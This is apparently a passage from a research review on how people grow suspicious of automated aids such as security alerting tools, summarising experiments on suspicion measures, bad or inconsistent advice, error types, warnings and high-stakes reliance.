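Some of the responses labelled as paranoid seem sensible, such as not answering the door to a stranger who is probably selling something, walking quickly away from a man who asks for money at a petrol station, and counting your change in front of the cashier. Each statement pairs the action with a feeling of certainty, so it's unclear how someone who would take the action without feeling certain should answer. Only two of the scenarios are about a computer or website that may be unsafe, so the index is a rather indirect measure for a security team.

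Evidence that the index predicts state suspicion is limited. Calhoun and colleagues report a positive relationship with initial suspicion in an experiment on group discussion, but the experiment had only 31 participants and the result was not statistically significant. Scores were also related to initial suspicion in a study of programmers' trust in code. Among more than 500 students, those with higher scores tended to be more neurotic and more paranoid. The index was meant to measure suspicion separately from paranoia, so its correlation with paranoia should not be too high.

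The same students' scores were unrelated to propensity to trust, a general willingness to trust others, but the trust measure had low reliability in that survey. A later experiment in the programme found a negative correlation between the two. *Exploring the Unique and Shared Variance of Propensity to Trust* found some evidence in two further studies that the traits are related but distinct. Each helped predict outcomes that the other did not fully account for.

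By contrast, Alarcon, Capiola and colleagues (2022) concluded in *A Bifactor Model of Trait Trust, Distrust, and Suspicion* that the three traits lie on one continuum. In a bifactor model, each item can reflect both a general factor shared by all the scales and something specific to its own scale. The model with a general factor for all three scales fitted best, and that factor was practically identical to the trust part of agreeableness, a standard personality trait.

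The two findings are compatible if the index mostly measures low trust and the small remainder still helps predict some outcomes. In that case, a team that already measures its analysts' propensity to trust would learn only a little more by adding the index. Neither finding shows that trust, distrust and suspicion are the same temporary state. People who distrust most readily may also become suspicious most readily, even if they feel distrust and suspicion at different times.

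### Trust questionnaires

The available evidence on suspicion of AI tools is mostly trust scores. A widely used questionnaire on trust in automated systems (Jian et al., 2000) has 12 statements that users rate from 1 to 7. One statement is about being suspicious of the system's "intent, action, or outputs". Researchers often reverse the ratings for this statement and the four other negative ones, then average all 12 into a single trust score.

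Averaging the answers into one trust score almost completely hides suspicion. If a user's answer to the suspicion item rises from 1 to 7 and the other answers stay the same, the score falls by only half a point. It would fall just as much if the user had found the system slightly less reliable and dependable. Researchers who have already used this questionnaire can at least report the suspicion item separately. Even then, a user who doubts the system's outputs because of a bug may agree with the item as strongly as one who suspects an intruder.

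Averaging the positive and negative items makes sense only if trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale. Rusk (2018) argued in *Trust and Distrust Scale Development* that they are separate. Raters sorted a large pool of statements by meaning, which left 38 items, and more than 100 undergraduates then answered these in a survey. Statistical analysis reduced the list to 20 items that measured trust and distrust separately. However, Rusk used the same survey data to choose the items and to confirm the result, which is weaker evidence than confirmation with a new sample.

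Capiola, Alarcon and colleagues (2022), in *The Same or Different?*, tested whether trust and distrust are separate or opposite ends of a single continuum. Participants completed measures of both before and after a trust game, in which they were randomly assigned to experience either trusting or distrusting behaviour over several rounds. The two measures were highly correlated, and the game affected both similarly. Capiola and colleagues therefore favour a single continuum and suggest that researchers may need to measure only trust.

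The experiment is stronger evidence than the sorting of statements by meaning, because it shows how both measures change with a person's experience. Sorting shows that people can tell trust and distrust apart as ideas, but the two could still rise and fall together. Some brain imaging results favour a separation, linking trust to regions associated with rational thought and distrust to regions associated with fear.

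Even if trust and distrust form a single scale, a middle score does not show suspicion, because the user might be new to the tool, indifferent to it, or satisfied on some days and annoyed on others. The advice to measure only trust is reasonable for a researcher studying distrust, but a security team that followed it could not tell whether its analysts think someone has tampered with the alerts.

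### Checks, time and overrides

A security tool can log how many extra checks analysts make, how long they spend on an alert and how often they override its recommendation, all without interrupting them. But analysts can do any of these things without being suspicious. For example, most participants in the chemical plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues checked imprecise alarms when they could, although nothing in the task suggested tampering.

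Time is especially hard to interpret as a measure of suspicion. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI assistant that suggests which background information an analyst should look at to investigate an intrusion alert. Among 13 participants who were not security analysts, the assistant improved accuracy by 21.1% and cut time per alert by 24%. Participants may have been faster because they had fewer doubts, but it is at least as likely that they found the relevant information sooner. The study was not designed to measure suspicion, and its timings can't separate these explanations.

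A team that counts only overrides will identify analysts who distrust the tool but miss suspicious analysts who leave the alert open.

Which check an analyst chooses is more informative than how many they run. Singh and colleagues trained their assistant on records of which types of information simulated analysts requested, and in what order. Similar records from real analysts could show whether someone looked for a technical fault or avoided the alerting tool. A team could offer two checks that take equally long, a diagnostic test inside the alerting tool and a look at the traffic using a separate system. An analyst who worries about a bug has reason to use the diagnostic, but one who suspects an intruder has reason to avoid it. Choosing the separate system is only a hint of perceived malintent, because that system is useful against bugs too.

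### Typing and writing

According to Calhoun and colleagues, Hirshfield and others aimed to train machine learning models to predict a person's trust and suspicion from keystrokes alone. The researchers recorded keystrokes while people played an online game in groups, and introduced a saboteur after the first session. Participants also answered 18 items from the state suspicion scale. The summary gives no sample size or accuracy figure.

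The saboteur appeared only after the first session, so a change in typing could also come from practice, tiredness or irritation with the game. A model trained to predict questionnaire scores also reproduces their faults. If the researchers train it on an average of all the items, it will rate a confused user and a mildly suspicious one as equally suspicious.

Written thoughts may reveal more about suspicion than typing behavior does. Khazon's experiment included a thought-listing task alongside the scale. In a security exercise, analysts could write down what they thought while looking at an alert. Raters could then count the alternative explanations and mark any that involved someone causing harm. This would measure cognitive activity more directly than four items with an alpha of .65, though it takes time and the raters have to agree.

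Air Force researchers have compared several such methods in two experiments. In the first, participants responded to a neutral writing prompt and to one meant to evoke suspicion. In the second, the prompts were meant to evoke trust and distrust. Agree-or-disagree ratings, reports of past behaviour, the length of the written response and the number of relevant words all changed with the prompts. Scores on an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people pair words, did not. The length of the response also depended on which condition came first, possibly because participants got tired. An analyst's short comment late in a shift may therefore reflect tiredness rather than a lack of doubt.

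### Brain and skin signals

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) estimates activity in areas near the surface of the brain from changes in their blood oxygen. It detects these changes by shining light through the skull and measuring how much returns. People can wear the sensors while sitting at a computer, which is impossible in an MRI scanner.

Hirshfield et al. (2014), in *Using Noninvasive Brain Measurement to Explore the Psychological Effects of Computer Malfunctions*, used fNIRS to record brain activity while people searched the web, and also recorded their skin responses. The researchers introduced two computer malfunctions and surveyed participants after each session. The brain data showed different mental and emotional responses to the malfunctions, which correlated with self-reported suspicion and trust. But malfunctions also frustrate people and give them more to do, so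 the correlation doesn't show that the sensors detected suspicion itself, particularly when the evidence for suspicion comes from the survey.

A smaller project targeted suspicion more directly by showing ten people video messages from a partner while the screen displayed either "Be Suspicious" or "Be Trusting". The researchers expected suspicion to activate brain regions involved in working out what other people intend, so they also gave participants a separate task known to activate those regions, for comparison. Ten people are too few to establish a general brain signature of suspicion. The instructions are also a problem, because Calhoun and colleagues note elsewhere that telling users to be suspicious may remove their uncertainty. Participants may have followed the instruction without being uncertain about their partner.

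Larger reviews add little on suspicion. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* notes that few fNIRS studies have measured trust or suspicion, and that MRI results on trust are hard to combine because studies differ in their tasks and definitions. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* found 11 studies that met its criteria, but its search terms included "distrust" and "mistrust" and not "suspicion". *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, another review, describes studies in which electrical signals from the scalp indicated surprise when automation made errors. Surprise may lead to suspicion, but a harmless glitch can also surprise people.

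Brain signals can also differ between real and fake material when people don't notice the difference. *The Crux of Voice (In)Security* (Neupane, Saxena and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier work in which a model used fNIRS data to tell whether someone was looking at a real or a phishing website. Its best area under the curve was 76%, meaning that, given one site of each kind, it would rank them correctly 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In their own experiment, Neupane and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in brain activity between a speaker's real voice and a synthetic copy. A brain measure that works for one kind of deception may therefore fail for another. Participants in these studies also knew they had to judge what was genuine, whereas analysts handling routine alerts are not usually thinking about that.

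A suspicion detector with an area under the curve of 76% would not be good enough to monitor analysts during a shift. Suppose it caught 69% of the moments when analysts were suspicious and wrongly flagged 31% of the others, as that figure roughly implies. If analysts were suspicious of one alert in 100, only about 2% of the detector's flags would be correct, which is the same base-rate problem that intrusion detectors have.

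Skin signals are easier to collect. *Detecting Fake News Belief via Skin and Blood Flow Signals* (2025) examines them as signs of whether people believe false news, and notes that researchers know little about physical responses to false information. Belief differs from suspicion, since someone can disbelieve a story without being uncertain about it.

The Air Force programme also developed an fNIRS device that works from 0.6 metres away. Its developers suggested using it to monitor personnel for states including trust and suspicion. They tested it on small groups, with about ten people at most in the first round. Participants held their breath, did a memory task or had the blood flow to one arm restricted. These tests checked whether the device could detect changes in blood flow and mental workload, but none measured suspicion. Using the device in a security operations centre could also affect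 the result, because analysts who know that a camera is monitoring their brain activity may well become suspicious of their employer.

### Combining the measures

A team can reduce some of these ambiguities by looking at the component scores and the log together. The table shows the patterns one would expect from five analysts who receive the log-server alert.

| Analyst | Malintent | Uncertainty | Cognitive activity | Likely action |
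| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusts the tool | Low | Low | Low | Disconnects the server |
| Distrusts the tool for its poor record | Low | Low | Low | Closes the alert |
| Is new to the job | Low | High | Low or moderate | Asks a colleague |
| Thinks the tool has a bug | Low | High | High | Runs the tool's diagnostics |
| Is suspicious | High | High | High | Checks from a separate system |

The trusting and distrusting analysts have the same component scores but do opposite things. The analyst who thinks there is a bug and the suspicious analyst might both spend half an hour on the alert, and a trust questionnaire could give them similar scores, but the malintent items distinguish them.

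An analyst might score high on all three components of suspicion and still make no extra checks, perhaps because sixty other alerts are waiting or there is no separate system to check against. An open question such as "What do you think caused this alert?" can help in such cases, as long as the team asks it before the rating items, which would otherwise suggest an answer.

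## Errors, warnings and other negative information

The analyst with the log-server alert might learn several discouraging things about the alerting tool. Its earlier recommendations may have been bad, or may have varied in quality from night to night. An alert may lack information it should contain. The tool may behave unexpectedly, for example by sending 100 alerts in a day instead of the usual 1,000 or so. Or a colleague may pass on a report that intruders have got into the vendor's systems.

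Bad advice is easy to confuse with inconsistent advice, but a tool that always gives bad advice is consistent, and its mistakes eventually stop surprising people. The most fully reported experiment on the subject compared the two but only partly separated them.

### The convoy experiment

In the convoy experiment, which Calhoun and colleagues report in full, 261 undergraduates chose routes through a city. On each trial, students saw a map with three possible routes, the sites of earlier roadside bombs and areas of recent hostile activity. They also saw six figures for each route, including its length, traffic density and road quality. A simulated Automated Route Management System then recommended a route in speech and text. After choosing, students found out whether their route was the best, a pass or a fail, and saw the recommendation again. They completed two practice trials and six scored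 ones. Those who did better than average entered a draw for gift cards worth $25 to $100.

The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three versions of the system. One always recommended the best route and another always recommended the worst. The third, mixed version recommended the best, middle and worst routes twice each. During training, every student heard that enemy agents might have hacked the system, which could make it unreliable.

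The researchers also varied how busy the students were. Some had no extra demands. Others had to work out the fuel for each route by hand, had only 15 seconds per trial, or both. They counted one demand as a moderate load and both together as a high load.

Students were generally most suspicious of the version that was always wrong, less suspicious of the mixed version, and least suspicious of the version that was always right. The researchers had expected the mixed version to arouse the most suspicion because it was the least predictable.

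The table gives the size of each effect as eta squared, the share of the variation in scores associated with differences between groups. The last column shows whether students who were generally more trusting had lower scores.

| Score | Quality of advice | Mental load | Lower in trusting students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malintent | .11 | Not significant | Yes |
| Uncertainty | .04 | Not significant | No |
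| Cognitive activity | Not significant | .03 | Yes |
| General suspicion | Not significant | .02 | Yes |
| Average of all 20 items | .05 | .03 | Yes |

Bad advice made students more likely to think that someone was misleading them, and less sure what was going on. But they did not report thinking harder about it or describe themselves as more suspicious. The effect on the overall average therefore comes largely from the malintent items. Since suspicion requires all three components at once, the experiment is better evidence that bad advice raises perceived malintent than that it makes people suspicious.

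Students' personalities mattered about as much as the system's record did. The significant correlations between propensity to trust and the suspicion scores ranged from -.15 to -.21, which corresponds to 2% to 4% of the variation. An analyst who doubts a tool more than a colleague does may therefore not have had worse experiences with it.

### Why consistently bad advice can look hostile

The researchers suggest that users notice a system's performance more than its consistency. Another possible explanation is that the always-wrong version did not look broken. A system that chose at random among three routes would, on average, pick the best, middle and worst routes twice each in six trials, as the mixed version did. The chance of it picking the worst route all six times is 1 in 729, so a system that reliably does this must have some information about which route is worst.

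Suppose a student who has heard the warning thinks there is a 5% chance that enemies control the system. If they do, it always recommends the worst route, and otherwise it picks at random. After six recommendations of the worst route, the chance that enemies control it is:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 1/729) = about 97%

However, the system would also recommend the worst route every time if a programmer had accidentally reversed the ranking. A student who initially thought this mistake as likely as a hack would end up giving each a chance of about 49%. More trials would not distinguish the two, because the system would make the same recommendations in either case.

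The experiment was also a weak test of inconsistency. About a third of the students with the mixed version answered after one scored trial, before they had seen any inconsistency in the scored advice, and another third answered after seeing only half of the trials. The researchers pooled all these students' answers.

The mixed version also gave better advice, on average, than the version that was always wrong. To isolate the effect of inconsistency, researchers could compare the mixed version with a system that always recommends the middle route. Both would give advice of the same average quality, so any difference in suspicion would be more likely to come from inconsistency. Until someone runs that comparison, a team has reason to worry about bad advice but little basis for deciding whether inconsistent advice is worse than consistently mediocre advice.

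The students also got feedback within moments of every choice, whereas a security analyst who closes an alert unread may never find out whether it was true. A detector whose alerts are mostly false because intrusions are rare is not choosing the worst answer each time. A closer parallel to the convoy system would be a tool that repeatedly recommended steps that would help an intruder, such as taking log servers offline.

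### Busy users

Mental load had a small effect, and it affected different parts of suspicion than bad advice did. Students under a heavier load reported less cognitive activity and less general suspicion. The researchers write in their discussion that load also lowered perceived malintent, but in their own test that effect was not significant.

The drop in cognitive activity may be an almost direct result of the time limit. One item asks whether the student spent time thinking of alternative explanations, and a student with 15 seconds to compare three routes has little time to do so. If the same happens in a security operations centre, a busy analyst might think that someone has tampered with an alert and still not look into it.

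The researchers had expected a heavy load to make suspicion uniformly low and to weaken the effects of bad advice and personality. None of this happened. Suspicion scores varied as much among the busiest students as among the others, and bad advice had no detectably smaller effect on them. The researchers suggest that the load may have been too light, since students could skip the fuel calculations and concentrate on the routes. The experiment could also easily have missed a moderate difference, because dividing 261 students among three versions of the system and three levels of load left about 29 in each group.

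### Which errors cost more trust

Two aids that make the same number of errors can leave different impressions. Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, asked 130 online participants to supervise an image classifier that they knew was trained to recognise only cats and dogs. In each of five rounds, participants had 18 seconds to check 15 labelled pictures and correct any mistakes. They started with a $5 bonus and lost 25 cents for every picture left with the wrong label.

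The classifier made five mistakes in every round and marked each with a yellow border to show low confidence. For one group, the mistakes were all on pictures of cats and dogs, and for the other, they were all on pictures of other small mammals, such as squirrels, which the classifier had not been trained to identify.

| Measure | Errors on cats and dogs | Errors on other animals | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
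| Understanding of how it works (1–5) | 2.85 | 3.18 | .039 |
| Perceived performance (1–5) | 3.14 | 3.38 | .127 |
| Perceived purpose (1–5) | 3.81 | 3.85 | .728 |
| Willingness to rely on it (1–7) | 3.51 | 3.60 | .729 |
| Errors corrected per round (out of 5) | 4.57 | 4.25 | .001 |
| Time to correct an error (seconds) | 9.6 | 9.1 | .026 |

The kind of error clearly affected only one of the four attitudes, and that result is fragile because a common correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below .0125 with four comparisons. But participants' written comments support it. People who saw a squirrel labelled as a cat could explain the mistake, since nobody had trained the classifier on squirrels. People who saw a dog labelled as a cat had to guess, and mentioned lighting, camera angle and breed.

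Harris and colleagues measured trust, not suspicion, and their participants had no reason to think that anyone had interfered with the classifier. Still, an error with an obvious innocent cause should make people less likely to suspect malintent. For example, an analyst can more easily see why a detector would flag an unannounced backup service than why it would miss an attack that it has caught every week for a year.

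However, participants corrected slightly fewer of the easily explained errors. The researchers suggest that people may have become complacent because the yellow borders seemed so dependable, but add that the difference is small and could be due to chance.

Every error in this experiment came with a sign of low confidence. An intruder who altered a security tool would probably want it to show high confidence when it is wrong. Harris and colleagues cite earlier work in which inexperienced users rated classifiers with low accuracy and high confidence as the least trustworthy.

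False alarms and misses might also have different effects. In the Air Force programme, Guznov and others compared them in an experiment with more than 120 participants, and expected false alarms to damage trust and reliance more. Calhoun and colleagues report that the study is complete but give only this expectation, not the results. The expectation is plausible because users see false alarms far more often than misses, which they may never discover. But one discovered miss could raise more suspicion of tampering than hundreds of false alarms, because an intruder has an obvious reason to suppress an alert.

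### Surprises and gaps

*Enhancing the understanding of suspicion development across time* (Barelka, Bobko and Wesselmann, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on discrepancies. In two experiments, participants worked with teammates in a virtual setting and became more suspicious when events differed from what they expected. The effect depended on whether they had a social or performance goal, and their impulsiveness also made a difference. The researchers do not list teammate type, human or virtual, among the confirmed influences.

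Barelka and others had earlier collected data from over 300 people playing Cyberball, an online ball-throwing game in which the other players can leave someone out. They expected an inverted U, with suspicion rising and then falling as discrepancies grew. In 2023, Barelka and colleagues summarised findings that included a positive effect of discrepancies but no downturn. For now, a team has more reason to expect a large surprise to raise suspicion than to send users straight to settled distrust.

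How surprising something is depends on what normally happens. Bowling and others applied this idea in an experiment in which participants judged exam scores. The researchers varied the gap between a student's supervised and unsupervised exam scores, and how much the student's scores usually fluctuated. A 20-point gap is more surprising for a student who always scores between 60 and 65 than for one whose scores range from 40 to 90. The researchers expected participants' own personalities to matter less when the cues were strong. They completed the experiment in 2016, but Calhoun and colleagues describe only its design.

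A security team can apply the same idea by dividing a change by its usual variation. If a tool sends 1,000 alerts on an average day with a standard deviation of 150, a day with 700 alerts is two standard deviations below normal, and a few days that quiet are normal over a year. If the standard deviation is 30, the same day is ten standard deviations below normal, and chance is a very poor explanation. The team can learn from this how unusual the change is, but not whether a fault, a public holiday or an intruder caused it.

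Missing information has less support as a cause of suspicion. In the trivia experiment, Bowling and others varied whether information was missing and whether there were negative discrepancies. They predicted that both would raise suspicion, especially among students who were not very trusting. By the time of the 2017 report, they had analysed the data and drafted a paper, but the report contains no results. The claim that missing information causes suspicion is therefore based on the theory and on older work, cited by Strang, about gaps in a policy.

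Missing information may also be too common to mean much. If a third of a tool's alerts lack the field that names the detection rule, analysts have probably stopped noticing. When a tool otherwise always fills in that field, an alert without it is also inconsistent with the tool's other alerts. An experiment on missing information would have to separate the effect of the missing field from the effect of the inconsistency.

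### Warnings and reputation

Every student in the convoy experiment heard the warning about hackers, so its effect is unknown. It may have raised suspicion of all three versions equally, or only of the version that was always wrong. It may also have had no effect, and students who received terrible advice may have suspected sabotage on their own.

Researchers could settle this with an experiment that warns half the participants and gives bad advice to half of each group. If people mainly use a warning to explain trouble, it should raise perceived malintent much more when the advice is bad. Researchers would need roughly 250 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect about as large as that of mental load in the convoy experiment.

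*Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019) provides the closest available evidence. In the study, 32 Air Force officers operated a simulated unmanned ground vehicle in eight scenarios, with an automated aid called Sentinel that alerted them when it detected a cyber-attack. The officers' suspicion rose when an attack and an alert occurred together, but not when an alert occurred without an attack. They also became more suspicious and looked for more information when an attack occurred without an alert.

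In the doctoral thesis *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, Gay (2017) suggests that an alert can prompt operators to search more widely for information, and that what they find may then make them suspicious. By this account, a false warning does little harm when users can check it and find that everything is normal.

That condition may not hold for a news story about a breach at a vendor. A Sentinel alert concerned one vehicle at one moment, whereas a general warning, like the one in the convoy experiment, gives users nothing specific to check and no clear point at which to stop worrying. The officers' result should therefore not reassure a manager who wants to circulate vague warnings. The sample of 32 people was also small, and Gay and colleagues note that military operators normally learn to trust their systems, so other users may react more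 strongly to an alert alone.

A system that behaves well can sometimes overcome users' initial suspicion. Harris and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which people expected an autonomous partner to act in its own interest, but it acted for their benefit. They behaved almost as trustingly as people who had expected a benevolent partner. This finding is encouraging for a vendor with a poor reputation and a good product. It is less helpful after a report of tampering, because an intruder who wants to stay hidden will let the tool work normally most of the time.

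### Whether bad news outweighs good

Psychologists have often argued that bad events affect people more than good events of similar size. If this applies to automated aids, one serious failure could undo the trust built by a long run of good alerts. Several results suggest this, but none of the studies compared good and bad news of equal size about an aid.

Gibson and colleagues had 49 students play an investment game and rate their trust in a human or robot partner after every round. During the first three rounds, when the partner kept its promises, trust rose by an average of 0.27 points per round. When the partner first broke a promise, trust fell by 1.06 points, and it fell by another 0.40 after the second broken promise. The first drop was about four times the average gain per round, and it left students less trusting than they had been after the first round. The pattern was similar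 for human and robot partners.

However, the students may not have been giving bad news too much weight. They expected the partner to keep its promises, so they learned little when it did. A dishonest partner might also behave well at first to attract larger loans. The broken promise was more informative, so a perfectly rational investor would also have reacted to it more strongly.

The same logic applies to a security tool. Suppose a sound tool mishandles one alert in 1,000 and a tool that an intruder controls mishandles one in 100. A single mishandled alert multiplies the odds of tampering by ten. Each properly handled alert lowers the odds by less than 1%, so it takes about 250 of them to offset the bad one. An analyst who is still wary a hundred good alerts after a bad one may therefore be reasoning well.

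Research on human teams also supports an imbalance between the effects of negative and positive information. *Initial development of perceptions of ability and intent factors of (un)trustworthiness* followed newly formed teams through three rounds of work and measured perceived trustworthiness and untrustworthiness separately. Signs of poor team performance raised perceived untrustworthiness and lowered perceived trustworthiness, while signs of good performance raised perceived trustworthiness but did not reduce perceived untrustworthiness. Views of teammates' abilities changed quickly, and views of their intentions changed at a steadier rate. If people judge software in the same way, a few weeks of good performance might restore an analyst's confidence in a tool's accuracy before dispelling the suspicion that someone has tampered with it. However, the findings may not apply to software,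 because the participants were judging people, who have intentions of their own.

The convoy results provide little evidence that bad advice affects suspicion much more than good advice does. If it did, the two worst recommendations should have made students almost as suspicious of the mixed version as of the version that was always wrong, but their suspicion was in between. The 2023 experiment with the autonomous partner also counts against the idea that a bad first impression always lasts.

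Without a direct test, the claim that people give negative information about automated aids more weight than it deserves comes mainly from general psychology. A direct test would need an aid that people expect to be mediocre. If participants expect it to be right half the time, researchers can make it right 70% of the time for one group and 30% for another, then compare how much suspicion changes in each group.

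### How long suspicion lasts

In the preliminary results of Khazon's experiment, suspicion rose and then declined. Khazon had expected the decline because people tire or lose the motivation to stay suspicious.

Participants could also have become less suspicious because they had found an answer or got used to the cue. Scoring the three components separately would help distinguish these explanations. People who have found an answer should be less uncertain, whereas tired people should think less about the problem but remain uncertain. This matters on night shifts because a drop in a tired analyst's suspicion is not evidence that the danger has passed.

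Gibson and colleagues found that suspicion rose suddenly rather than gradually. It did not change significantly while the partner kept its promises, then rose by about one point after the first broken promise. The further rise after the second was not statistically significant. The partner returned to honesty in the last round, but the researchers had to exclude that round from the analysis because their statistical model did not work with it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether one honest act reduces suspicion.

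Barelka and colleagues examined what happens when discrepancies appear and then stop, and report a contrast effect over time. A contrast effect generally means that people judge something by comparison with what came before. If this is what happened, a tool that returned to normal after a run of discrepancies could seem more reassuring than one that had never shown any. A security team would be wrong to feel reassured, since an intruder may stop interfering once they have what they wanted.

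Some people may stay suspicious longer than others. Bobko, Bratt and Hirshfield designed an experiment in which people would search the web while the screen flashed, pages loaded slowly, websites used stilted English and screams came from nearby corridors. The disturbances would then stop while the search continued. The researchers predicted that more intelligent, creative, neurotic or generally suspicious participants would take longer to calm down. They collected data, but Calhoun and colleagues give no results.

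### How it spreads

Suspicion can grow when people talk to each other. In the Air Force programme's group discussion experiment, 31 participants watched videos of students explaining their test scores. Some of the students had cheated, but participants did not know which. Participants were significantly more suspicious after discussing the videos in groups, particularly when one member was secretly working for the researchers and voiced suspicion, and the effects were large.

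There is reason for caution about their size, because people in the same discussion influence one another and so are not fully independent observations. Even groups of three would have made only about ten groups. Participants were also judging people who might have lied, whereas an alert has no face or tone of voice to discuss. A team of analysts can often check the facts behind an alert, and what they can check probably determines whether discussion would make them more suspicious or help them find an innocent explanation.

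Suspicion might also carry over from one task to another. Bragg and others planned an experiment in which one group would play Bang!, a card game with secret roles, and another would play President, a card game that does not encourage suspicion. The researchers would then measure both groups' suspicion during an unrelated task, probably the one with the exam scores. As of the last update, in 2016, they were ready to collect data. A similar experiment in a security team could test whether analysts who have just dealt with a real phishing attack become more suspicious of the next routine alert.

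## High-risk settings

High stakes do not necessarily make people suspicious of an automated aid. Someone can worry more about a mistake without thinking that anyone is trying to mislead them. They can also doubt an alert and act on it anyway. How people respond depends partly on what makes the situation risky.

### Four kinds of risk

"Risk" can mean the loss from a wrong decision, the chance of an attack, the user's personal accountability or time pressure.

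A mistake about the log server would do more harm than a mistake about a test machine, so its alerts are worth checking even when a mistake is less likely. The potential harm doesn't in itself make an alert more or less likely to be true, but it can be indirect evidence. An intruder has more to gain by forging an alert about the log server than one about a spare printer, so it is reasonable to be a little more suspicious of the log server alert.

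A higher chance of attack can justify more or less doubt about alerts, depending on the target. If attacks on the company's network became ten times as common and the detector stayed equally good, the share of alerts that are true would rise from 8% to 47%. If attacks on the alerting tool became more common, analysts would have reason to doubt its alerts more. A manager who tells staff that the threat level is high should therefore say what is under threat.

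Accountability could change what analysts do without changing how suspicious they are of alerts. If supervisors punish missed intrusions, analysts are safest acting on every alert, but if they punish needless shutdowns, analysts are safest waiting. Following the tool's advice may also give analysts an excuse if things go wrong.

Time pressure gives people less chance to think, and busier students in the convoy experiment reported less suspicion. An emergency could therefore both raise the stakes and lower suspicion.

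### Two predictions about high stakes

One prediction is that high stakes make people wary of algorithms. Someone may let a program choose a recipe but want a doctor to read their scan. The opposite prediction is that high stakes make people act on alerts, because a needless response usually does far less harm than a disaster.

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) found that people avoided algorithms more often when the consequences were more serious. But the tasks also differed in other ways. The less serious ones were finding a date, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather, and the more serious ones were driving, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files. People may want a human to assess a criminal case for reasons unrelated to the stakes.

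Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, avoided this problem by using the same task throughout. They asked 150 students whether a company should follow a management consultant who was right 60% of the time or a computer program that was right 70% of the time. The share of students who chose the consultant was 17% when the decision hardly mattered to the company and 31% when a bad decision could ruin it. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .056).

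The effect was larger among the 99 business students, whose preference for the consultant rose from 12% to 36%. The researchers suggest that these students may have been more familiar with such decisions. However, the same figures imply that preference for the consultant fell from 30% to 21% among the other 51 students, so the result may not apply to people in general.

This experiment measured students' choice of adviser, not their trust or suspicion. In the high-risk version, only the imaginary company had more to lose, because every student earned €1 for a successful decision whichever version they read. The students also chose an adviser before receiving any advice, whereas an analyst usually has an alert on the screen already and no human expert offering a rival opinion.

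The chemical plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues are closer to an analyst's situation. They also fit the second prediction better, because participants who could check alarms treated a miss as worse than a false alarm.

Chancey and Handley propose in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* that trust affects people's dependence on an alarm only when they have a clear choice and something at risk. If they are right, an experiment in which participants risk nothing may understate how much trust matters at work.

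### Doubting an alert and acting on it

Both predictions can be right, because a person's opinion of an alert is only one influence on how they respond to it. With a possible loss of $5,000, an 8% chance that the alert was true was too low to justify disconnecting the log server. Suppose the possible loss is instead $50,000, there is no time for a check, and the higher stakes make the analyst more sceptical, so that they put the chance at 4%. The threshold for disconnecting the server falls from 20% to 2%, so the analyst now has good reason to disconnect it, despite thinking the alert is half as likely to be true.

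This reasoning applies to ordinary false alarms. If the analyst thinks an intruder forged the alert, high stakes are instead a reason to check the traffic through a separate system.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) shows that people can become warier of advice and still follow it too often. The researchers asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the vehicle a character drives, and chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. Some earned 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one.

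In an experiment with 843 people, those who could consult an AI did so for an average of 5.27 of six questions when no money was at stake and 4.53 when it was. Having money at stake raised the share of questions they declined to answer from 2% to only 8%, compared with 41% among people who had money at stake but no access to the AI. People with access got about three-quarters of the questions wrong even when mistakes cost them money.

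In a further experiment with 853 people, the AI's answer appeared automatically, which is closer to receiving an alert. With money at stake, participants who saw the answer declined 7% of questions, while those who did not see it declined 39%.

These experiments measured behaviour, and one also measured confidence, but none measured suspicion. The losses were real but tiny, and larger losses might have made people more careful. Participants also had little information for judging the advice, whereas an analyst can often look at the underlying data.

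People can also respond differently to advice to act and advice not to act. In *Knowing When to Pass*, participants bet on basketball games with help from an AI, and their pay depended on how well they did. When the AI was more reliable, they were more likely to follow its advice not to bet, but no more likely to follow its advice to bet. The experiment varied the AI's reliability, not the stakes, but studies of stakes should still record compliance and reliance separately, since one may change without the other.

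### When a severe false alarm comes last

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) compared a high-stakes setting with a lower-stakes one. They asked 364 online participants to imagine being either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children from harmful images. Each participant saw 14 images that an AI device had labelled, said whether they agreed with each label and then learned the correct one.

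In most groups the device made one mistake, a false alarm about something harmless. The mistake came first, last or at a random point in between. In a preliminary study, 117 other people had rated possible mistakes as severe or not. The main participants rated their trust in the device on a five-point scale at the end. They earned a flat rate, so a wrong answer did not reduce their pay.

The table gives average trust for both settings combined.

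| Type of false alarm | First image | Random point | Last image | No error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

Trust was lowest when a severe false alarm came last, while a minor one made almost no difference whenever it came. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." The two groups in the last column saw no errors but still differed by 0.14, so differences of that size probably mean little. When the researchers left out these groups, severity and timing still had significant effects, but the evidence that timing matters more for severe errors was weaker (p = .08).

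Freel and colleagues conclude that the order of outputs can influence users "especially in 'low-risk' contexts". This claim relies mainly on written comments. Social media participants who saw a severe error first often said their opinion of the device improved as it got the other images right, but military participants tended to remain cautious.

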